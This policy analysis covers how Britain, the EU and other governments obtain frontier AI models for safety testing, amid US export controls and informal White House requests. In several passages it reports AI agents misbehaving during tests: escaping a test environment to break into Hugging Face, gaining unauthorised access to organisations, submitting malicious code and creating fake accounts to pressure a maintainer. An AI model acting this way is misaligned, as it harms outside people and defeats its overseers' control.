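On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. It handled Mythos 5 more cautiously, and was still coordinating with the US government on which other Glasswing members, American and foreign, would get it. The company had earlier planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), published two days after the controls ended, noted that the department could still withdraw access.

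Foreign governments drew different lessons from the episode. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament on 7 July that frontier models made up a small proportion of the country's demand for AI. It said export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect access to these models, so Singapore should be realistic, use what it could get and deal with several providers. That approach is sensible for ordinary uses, but using several American providers offers little protection against restrictions imposed by the US government.

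A British paper on the episode, summarised by the University of Surrey, recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Allies would then at least be asking the US government, which has the power to grant such a guarantee. A guarantee from Washington would also be hard to enforce, but breaking one would damage diplomatic relations in a way that the June order largely did not, because the United States had promised the allies nothing.

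### Review before release and the White House Accord

The executive order of 2 June remains the basis for American testing before release. It provides for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days and expressly creates no licensing requirement. HSF Kramer doubts that the review is really voluntary, since developers now know that the government can impose export controls at the last minute. OpenAI's behaviour supports this view. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an export order, and gave the authorities the partners' names.

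Anthropic made further promises to the US government when access to its models was restored. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and provide engineers to help. It will quickly notify them of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its reports on hostile activity before publishing them. These promises go well beyond what its published MOUs offer partner governments. They do not forbid Anthropic from giving foreign institutes the same, but according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it launched Mythos 5.1 in September without letting AISI test it first.

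On 29 September, companies signed a second set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. The accord covers AI in general, since "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for the whole technology, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). In early December, Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

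Neither arrangement, as these lawyers and reporters describe it, mentions foreign governments. The executive order provides for review by federal agencies, and the Accord's deadlines concern the companies' own staff, auditors and controls. An auditor's findings could be very useful to a safety institute in London or Canberra, but the institute would have to get them from the company or the US government.

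## The US request to test new models before Britain does

In September 2026 Britain's AISI lost early access to some of the newest American models. The White House had asked the developers not to share them, and they apparently complied, although no law or order required them to. Britain regained access in October, also informally.

### Mythos 5.1 stays in the United States

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times report.

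Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards, as with the previous generation. Anyone could buy Fable 5.1, but Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.1 only through two "trusted access" programmes, one for people who defend computer systems and one for life scientists. It said that only certain US organisations could have Mythos 5.1 for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access to other partners, including foreign ones.

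AISI could still have opened an account and tested Fable 5.1. But testers need the version with fewer safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do, and that version stayed in the United States.

In the same week, by contrast, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, even though OpenAI rates the model's cybersecurity capability as "critical", Jones reports. So a model's danger alone cannot explain why AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

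The US government may already have been involved in deciding who got access to new models. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners that would get their strongest models. CNBC cited two unnamed sources, and the White House said participation was voluntary. If the sources were right, Anthropic may not have felt free to add a British government body to its list.

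British ministers said little in public. The Cabinet Office said AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the matter in the Commons, Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. ITPro put the blame on the companies, reporting fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

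### What the White House asked for

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Both companies declined to comment. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's two directors, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

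A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The first reason has some merit. A government that learns early what a model can break into can start repairs sooner, and it is safer if few people know about the weakness in the meantime. But British and American networks run much of the same software, so if AISI finds that a model can exploit a common browser, the warning is useful to the US too. The two countries' institutes had also been testing models together since 2024. Withholding a model from Britain also does little to keep it from an enemy. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile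 state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

Washington could have made a better argument by pointing out that models under test at AISI had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in July. An American official could reasonably have asked to see the institute's new controls before it received anything more powerful. But the reason given to Politico was the security of American systems, a concern AISI could do nothing to address.

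The claim of a settled policy is harder to assess. AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June, and GPT-6 Astra three weeks before Politico's report. American agencies may well have seen these models first, but that order would have mattered little to Britain as long as AISI still had time for its own tests.

The time left for British testing is short. If American testers use most of the 30 days that the June executive order allows them and the developer launches as soon as they finish, AISI gets the model on the same day as the public. The developer could delay the launch by another fortnight so that AISI can test the model first, but each week of delay costs it sales and gives rivals a chance to overtake it.

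Something like this may have happened in September. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. Kelly counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic has declined to submit a model to AISI, though neither company confirmed it. AISI could then test the public versions like any customer, but it could no longer find faults before launch.

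The request concerned models that AISI can get only from their developers. The American review process that officials were finalising in August would cover only closed models, which their developers keep under tight control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). AISI can download open-weight models without permission.

### Why access came back

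The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House. The White House did not publicly explain the change, so any account of its motives is partly speculative.

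The Telegraph credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to Butcher. This is plausible, but the story also flattered Narayan the day before he was due to give a big speech in London on 12 October. British lobbying had failed completely in June, when ministers wanted the export order to exempt a whole country's users. Their request in October was much smaller. They asked only for one government institute to test models, which didn't require changing a legal order.

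Reuters saw the reversal as part of a softer American attitude to AI safety. On 9 October President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But shortly before that, Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

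It is also possible that American agencies had finished testing the September models, since the request was only to wait until they had. That would explain why AISI could have those models, but not why the administration also cleared the way for later ones. The most likely explanation is that Narayan pressed for a small concession when the White House was becoming less hostile to safety testing.

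*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says access had been interrupted for 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. But the White House may have made its request earlier, and by 11 October, 40 days had passed since Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement.

The clearest evidence that testing resumed is AISI's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The Telegraph reported that the restored access also covered Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but AISI does not seem to have published a comparable pre-release test of either company's models since then. AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), dated 23 October, examines why an older Anthropic model, Mythos 5, misbehaved during the July tests. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to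 a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. Anthropic also analysed this behaviour. The two organisations were evidently still cooperating, but on a model that Anthropic had released in June.

### An arrangement that needs two permissions

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Its access therefore depends on the developer's goodwill. Since the events of September, it has also depended on the developer's home government not objecting.

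Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly broke its memorandum with Britain. Anthropic had agreed to continue a research collaboration with AISI, which it could do while withholding one model. OpenAI had not committed to showing AISI anything before release. Google's loosely worded promise of "priority technical access" would be the hardest to reconcile with a rule that the US tests models first.

The request was in some ways harder for Britain to deal with than the June export order. The order was a legal document with a stated scope, and critics could challenge it in court and in Congress. Britain learned the details of the request from a newspaper in September. There was no published text, so nobody could check which models the request covered or when it would end, and there was no decision to challenge in court.

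The companies could legally have refused, but they had good reason to comply because the same government had shown in June that it could shut down a model within hours. That month OpenAI had also limited a launch at the administration's request. Sam Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said at the time that the voluntary framework promised in the executive order did not yet exist. Since OpenAI had accepted limits on its own launch despite these objections, it was unlikely to fight the administration over a British test.

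### A legal duty to share models

Britain could require developers by law to give AISI a model before they supply it to British customers. Such a law is clearly attractive after September, because a developer asked by the White House to hold a model back could answer that British law required it to share the model and that a request did not exempt it. At present, a developer that wants to help AISI cannot give that answer.

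The duty would be much less effective against an American order. A developer facing a US export ban and a British disclosure law could not obey both, and it would obey its home government. It could also avoid the conflict by not selling the model in Britain. British hospitals and banks would then lose access to the model, while attackers elsewhere could still use it against them.

A duty that applied only to products sold in Britain would have missed Mythos 5.1, which was not available to British organisations. Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model, was on general sale. Parliament could close this gap by applying the duty to the underlying model and requiring the developer to provide a version without safeguards. American officials would probably find such a law much more objectionable, because it would require companies to send the most dangerous form of their technology abroad.

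Even a well-drafted duty would give AISI only information. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that testing before release has limited use if the testers cannot verify that a model is safe and the company does not have to listen to them. A peer made a similar complaint in the Lords in June and asked for a power to delay dangerous models. That would be a far bigger step, because AISI would become a regulator whose decisions could cost a company billions, and it would have to defend them in court.

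Some MPs want to go further. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would make it illegal to develop superintelligent AI in Britain and oblige ministers to track and limit systems that might lead to it. It is a private member's bill, and few of those become law without the government's support. The government's own plans in October were more modest. Narayan was to propose that companies running critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. Ministers would then learn about attacks, but AISI would not gain access to new models.

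The main fear about compulsion is that AISI would lose its close relationship with the companies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute's position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. The Substack writer tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, calls it "the trusted partner to AI developers" for evaluating dangerous capabilities. This trust has practical value because it would be very difficult to require by law the weekly meetings and the inside view of its safeguards that OpenAI gave AISI's testers in 2025. A company that expected its answers to be used against it might hand over the model, as the law required, but send everything else through its lawyers.

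One decent reply is that a law could set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more, which they would still have reason to do because AISI finds faults they want to fix. Another is that ministers could give the power to demand a model to a separate regulator and leave the testing to AISI, so that the engineers in the weekly meeting would not issue penalties. The separation would be imperfect, because AISI's findings would still reach the regulator, but companies would know in advance which findings AISI had to pass on.

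The companies may also mind less than this argument assumes. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he had spoken directly to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry believed intervention was needed. They may have meant rules that apply equally to all their rivals, rather than a British power to inspect their models. Still, a close relationship alone does not guarantee access. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 in September, even though its relationship with Anthropic was about as close as any between a developer and a foreign government.

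### A wider role in assurance

Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead think AISI has become too dependent on early access to new models and should find more work that doesn't require it. Their main proposal concerns assurance, which means checking AI systems on behalf of the people who buy or rely on them.

AISI already has a useful tool for this in Inspect, its free software for running tests on models. Other national safety institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. With steady government support it could become the industry's standard tool, and new British testing firms would not have to build their own. AISI could also help define what a firm must be able to do before it checks AI systems in, say, the electricity grid. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing organisations, could then approve firms that met the standard.

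Britain also has a commercial interest in AI assurance. British assurance firms and related organisations already support 12,500 jobs and add more than £1 billion a year to the economy. In 2025 the government calculated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right help. That would be roughly twentyfold growth, so the figure is best read as a hope. The help announced so far includes an £11 million innovation fund.

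The two also want AISI to do more research on unsolved problems. One is how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. A way to do this would have helped the Australian officials who spent days establishing what OpenAI's agent had done. Another is how to verify what a developer or a country claims about its AI. The two argue that Britain is well placed to be an impartial mediator because it is not one of the two AI superpowers.

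All of this has the advantage that the White House cannot easily stop it, since a British firm can test a bank's chatbot whether or not AISI has seen the next Claude. But assurance firms mostly examine products that are already in use, with their safeguards on, and they cannot warn ministers about a model before attackers have it. AISI's standing in the field also comes largely from its work on unreleased models. If it lost access to them for long, its tests would fall behind what the newest models can do, and it would have less to teach the firms.

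Staffing is the other constraint. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concede that AISI must not overstretch its technical experts, and they would not have it fund research or run public-sector AI projects. Ministers would also have to deliberately widen AISI's remit, because supporting an industry is quite different from security research. Because the plan is a poor substitute for early testing, it makes most sense as an addition, and as insurance in case early testing stops again.

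### The case for keeping the voluntary model

The voluntary arrangement has a good record. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and developers have fixed many of the faults its testers reported. The arrangement also survived the September request. Ministers regained access within weeks, while a bill would have taken at least months. AISI finished testing OpenAI's next major model within five weeks of the Telegraph's report.

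Supporters can also argue that a law would provoke the government whose tolerance AISI most needs. The American testing body's duties include resisting foreign rules that Washington finds burdensome. A British law requiring American companies to send their models to London would be an obvious target, and the White House might respond by ordering what it had previously only requested.

This is a serious argument, but it implies that Britain should avoid asserting a right because the United States might object. Access on those terms is worth having while it lasts, but it is a weak basis for national security planning because the next interruption could come when AISI has found, or would have found, a serious danger before anyone else.

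The voluntary model also leaves AISI with few formal duties to anyone outside government. In his letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), sent on 7 September, Byrne, who chairs that Commons committee, complained to de Zoete that a July request to meet the institute had not been confirmed for almost two months. AISI had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. A scheduling dispute is weak evidence of a deeper problem, and AISI was dealing with a security incident that summer. But MPs cannot easily judge whether the institute needs new powers if they struggle to question its directors.

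On balance, a narrow legal duty seems worth having. It would be most useful in a case like September's, when a developer might be willing to share a model but needs a reason to say no to Washington. But it would fail against a formal export ban, and ministers would still need the companies' voluntary help to make good use of any model they obtained.

### What the institute told the Prime Minister

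AISI's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave their own view of the danger in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. Burnham read two passages to senior MPs the next day, and the government published the four-page letter that afternoon. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of the exchange.

In the first passage, the directors told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involved. In the second passage, they concluded, again stressing their uncertainty, that AI could outpace people's "ability to oversee and control" it unless something changes.

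The directors' caution makes the warning more credible. The warning also carries some weight because few public bodies have tested as many models before release as AISI has, and because AISI depends on the companies' goodwill and so has a reason to avoid alarming statements about their work.

Both passages are about the pace of AI development and don't mention AISI's powers, but they are relevant to what Britain should ask for. If companies are using unreleased models to build the next ones, some of the risk arises inside the company, long before Britain receives a nearly finished model. A right to test each model just before launch would come too late to reveal much about that risk.

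Burnham responded with four principles that he intends to take into Britain's G20 presidency next year. Under these principles, humans would keep control of AI at every level, developers would be open about risks and report incidents rapidly, independent experts would check how developers manage those risks, and AI would serve the public good. He suggested that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", where they could watch a model's development from the start.

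The company could still limit what outside experts published. Liam Byrne, the committee chair, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. An export order like the one in June would also cover British experts, even inside an American laboratory. Embedding staff would show Britain much more of what the companies are doing, but the US government could end the arrangement just as quickly.

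## Access by law in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to require a frontier developer to hand over documents or open a model to inspection, whereas British ministers can only ask. The Commission's power comes from the EU's AI Act. Under Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

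### What developers must do

Under Article 53, the developer, or "provider", of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that the Commission can request, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

The heavier duties concern models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add others. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the line. Under Article 55, it must then:

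- evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and document the tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack

OpenAI's memorandum with Britain and Anthropic's with Australia contain no duty to report incidents. Under the Act, developers evaluate their models themselves, and Article 55 does not require them to show a model to a government before release.

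### The Code of Practice

The phrase "without undue delay" could mean a day or a month. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes such terms more specific. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework stating how much risk it will accept, and tests each model against it. It also brings in independent outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already found safe or it cannot find anyone qualified. Before launch, it normally sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Commission therefore receives a report at about the time when Britain's AISI, if its arrangements with the company work as intended, has already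 had access to the model itself.

The chapter also sets deadlines for a first incident report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a French health portal instead of an Australian one, and the breach had counted as serious, the five days would have ended on 17 August, counting from 12 August, when OpenAI's security team recorded the case. OpenAI emailed Australia 24 days after that deadline would have passed.

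Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Microsoft signed too. In 2025, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Act still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the Code. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they are meeting their legal duties, but Meta has to show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission had said that companies that didn't sign could expect more scrutiny, according to Euronews (2025), and it must consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine. By June 2026 Meta had not signed a testing agreement with the US government either. A voluntary system does little when a company doesn't want to take part, which is probably the best single argument for a law.

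### What the Commission can demand

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission now has four main powers over general-purpose models.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It must give its reasons and a deadline |
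| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, and request access for this | The documents were not enough, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request that a developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | To request risk reduction, it needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to reply |

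The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Under Article 101, a developer that withholds information or access to hide a breach can be fined for the refusal itself.

The EU's rules on access are much more explicit than the published memoranda. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, even beyond what the developer's own employees can see. Officials can make the company switch off its logs so that it cannot watch their tests. The company must also remove any technical constraint that would "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". This seems to cover a model's safeguards, which developers switch off voluntarily for British testers.

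If the matter is urgent, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case. It must have evidence that on its face shows an infringement, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. In an ordinary case, which is slower, a company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

The July 2026 amendments to the Act did not delay any of these powers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The amendments postponed the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

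The same amendments gave the AI Office more power over AI systems (finished products such as ChatGPT) when one company makes both the product and the underlying model. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, officials investigating such a product can enter the company's premises, seal its records and impose daily penalties. The new powers do not cover the models themselves, and the premises must be in the EU, while most of the laboratories where American developers train their models are outside it.

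### The wait for Mythos

The EU first sought access to Anthropic's Mythos models in the spring of 2026, when it had no power to demand access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model in May. Anthropic declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

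Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described ENISA as the first EU agency to get the model.

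The US export order then interrupted plans for access. On 1 July, the day after the order ended, the Commission confirmed that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by about 10 September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

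The Commission does not seem to have used Article 92 to get access to Mythos. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP report, describes a negotiation that ended with Anthropic granting access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA supports the Commission but does not enforce the AI Act. There is no public sign that the AI Office has had a Mythos model of its own to test.

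The prospect of a binding demand may have encouraged Anthropic to share the model, but the dates are weak evidence for this. The company made its offer two months before the powers began, and ENISA got the model more than five weeks after they did. American permission probably mattered more, because Anthropic spent the summer working out with the US government which foreign organisations could have Mythos 5.

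AISI, which had only a voluntary arrangement, had tested Mythos 5 before its release in June. By the time ENISA got the model, Anthropic had already launched its successor, Mythos 5.1, for American organisations. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sooner after its release, and was testing it the same month, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Next Web also notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had specified which configuration of Mythos ENISA had, so the model's safeguards may have been on during the tests.

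### The first requests for information

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that she said some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

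Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, notes that each document was titled "Simple request for information". Under the amended rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. The Act makes no such exception for models, and Virkkunen had said before August that requests would become mandatory. The title may just reflect the Commission's practice in other fields, but a developer could use it to test the AI Office's authority.

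Two recipients were OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission was investigating both companies over hacks by their agents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. The office asked about external evaluation, how the companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

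The EU has already used the law to obtain, or at least demand, something that voluntary cooperation did not provide. The law may also have led to an earlier warning. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. The company was apparently slower to contact Australia, where it had no such duty, although the Hugging Face case was also far more conspicuous and harder to keep quiet.

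It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. Lawyers told reporters that its exemption for research puts testing beyond the AI Office's reach. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the agents were being tested when they escaped. If the lawyers are right, the Act has the same gap as a memorandum that provides only for tests of nearly finished models.

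The Act itself provides a decent answer. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, and developers must notify the Commission of a large model while they are still building it. Those provisions would make little sense if developers had no duties before launch. The exemption in Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI never meant to test its agent on Hugging Face, so a court might not accept that this was such testing. The Commission's position looks stronger for a model that later goes on sale in Europe than for one that is never released.

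The Commission does not seem to have fined a frontier developer under the AI Act, ordered one to withdraw a model or made a binding demand for access. Its investigation of X over sexually explicit images made with the chatbot Grok is under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Four months is too short to call this timidity. The Commission had also told companies, in a notice titled *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It said it would keep relying mainly on what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its powers when those were not enough.

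Staff numbers may partly explain this caution. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety shortly before enforcement began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, which held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. Under Article 90, the panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which is one way an Article 92 evaluation can begin.

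### Where the law stops

The AI Act is a firmer basis for access than a memorandum. A new chief executive cannot abandon it, and a developer cannot escape it by declining to sign. The Commission can punish a refusal, and its officials don't depend on a company's goodwill to keep their access. Changing the Act takes a vote of the European Parliament and the agreement of the member states' governments. They amended it in July, under heavy pressure to simplify the rules, but left the provisions on frontier models unchanged.

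The Act's duties attach to the underlying model, so the Commission could arguably have demanded access to Mythos 5.1 because Fable 5.1 was on general sale. A British law limited to products on sale would not have covered Mythos 5.1.

But a developer can keep a model out of Europe. Meta did so in 2024 with versions of its Llama models that could process images, citing unpredictable European regulation. A company that supplies nobody in the EU has placed nothing on the EU market and has no duties there. This may have been true of Mythos Preview in April, if none of the firms with early access used it in Europe. A company can also cite the Code to justify holding a model back. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* notes that the guidance on systemic risk recommends precautions such as staged access and vetted users, which Anthropic used for Mythos.

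A developer that withholds a model from Europe loses the sales it would have made there. Most companies will therefore do so only for a short time or for their most dangerous models, which are also the ones European officials most need to see.

The developer's home government is the harder obstacle. The European law would work no better than a British one against another export order like June's, because the developer would still obey Washington. The Commission could fine the company for this, but that would create a dispute with the United States, which has already threatened tariffs, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It could instead order the company to withdraw the model, but Europeans would then have no access to it, just as under the export order.

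The Act should be more useful against an informal request like September's, but timing still limits it. The Commission has a clear right to a model only after launch, by which time American agencies would normally have finished their tests. A developer could therefore satisfy both governments by giving the Americans the model first and withholding it from the Europeans until launch.

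## Declarations and networks with many members

Only European officials can use the AI Act's power to demand a model. Elsewhere, governments have tried to cooperate through a network of testing institutes, agreements between pairs of institutes, declarations that developers help write, and talks at the G20 and the United Nations. These efforts have produced better test methods and more promises from companies, but they apparently haven't given governments any models they couldn't already get.

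### The network of safety institutes

Nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, six months after leaders in Seoul had promised to cooperate. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither China nor India belongs, so most of the world's people live outside the network. Developers are not members either, although people from industry have attended some of the network's meetings.

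In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The British government, which became the network's coordinator, presented the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* as a renewed focus on the science of testing.

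The new name fits what the members had mostly been doing. It may also have helped them stay together, because governments can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on how much of it is too dangerous. They give different reasons for taking part. British ministers talk about public trust in AI. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American agency says it hopes to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it intends to keep advocating for US interests in the network.

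### Three institutes test the same model

The first joint test began before the network launched. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, so they needed nobody's permission. They used three public sets of questions. One consists of school mathematics problems, and another covers fourteen languages. The third tests reading comprehension and includes questions whose answers are not in the passage, to check whether the model makes them up.

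The testers knew that the first two sets were probably too easy to reveal much about a modern model. They wanted to see whether three competent teams would get the same score, and at first the teams' scores differed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results.

| Institute | Mathematics, first score | Mathematics, after correction | Reading comprehension |
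|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| Britain | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

In mathematics, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to two settings. One was how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text, since a correct solution could be marked wrong if the software looked in the wrong place. The other was the limit on how much the model could write.

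The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. The American testers let the model reason before answering and spent time improving their instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions and did not let it reason first. The British score was 9.4 points lower than the American one on F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer it gives).

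The three reading scores differed because the teams had put different amounts of effort into getting the best out of the model, not because any of the scores was a mistake. This hardly matters with school-level questions, but with questions about building a weapon, a team that makes little effort may report that a dangerous model is safe. A government that receives another institute's score therefore needs to know how the testers got it.

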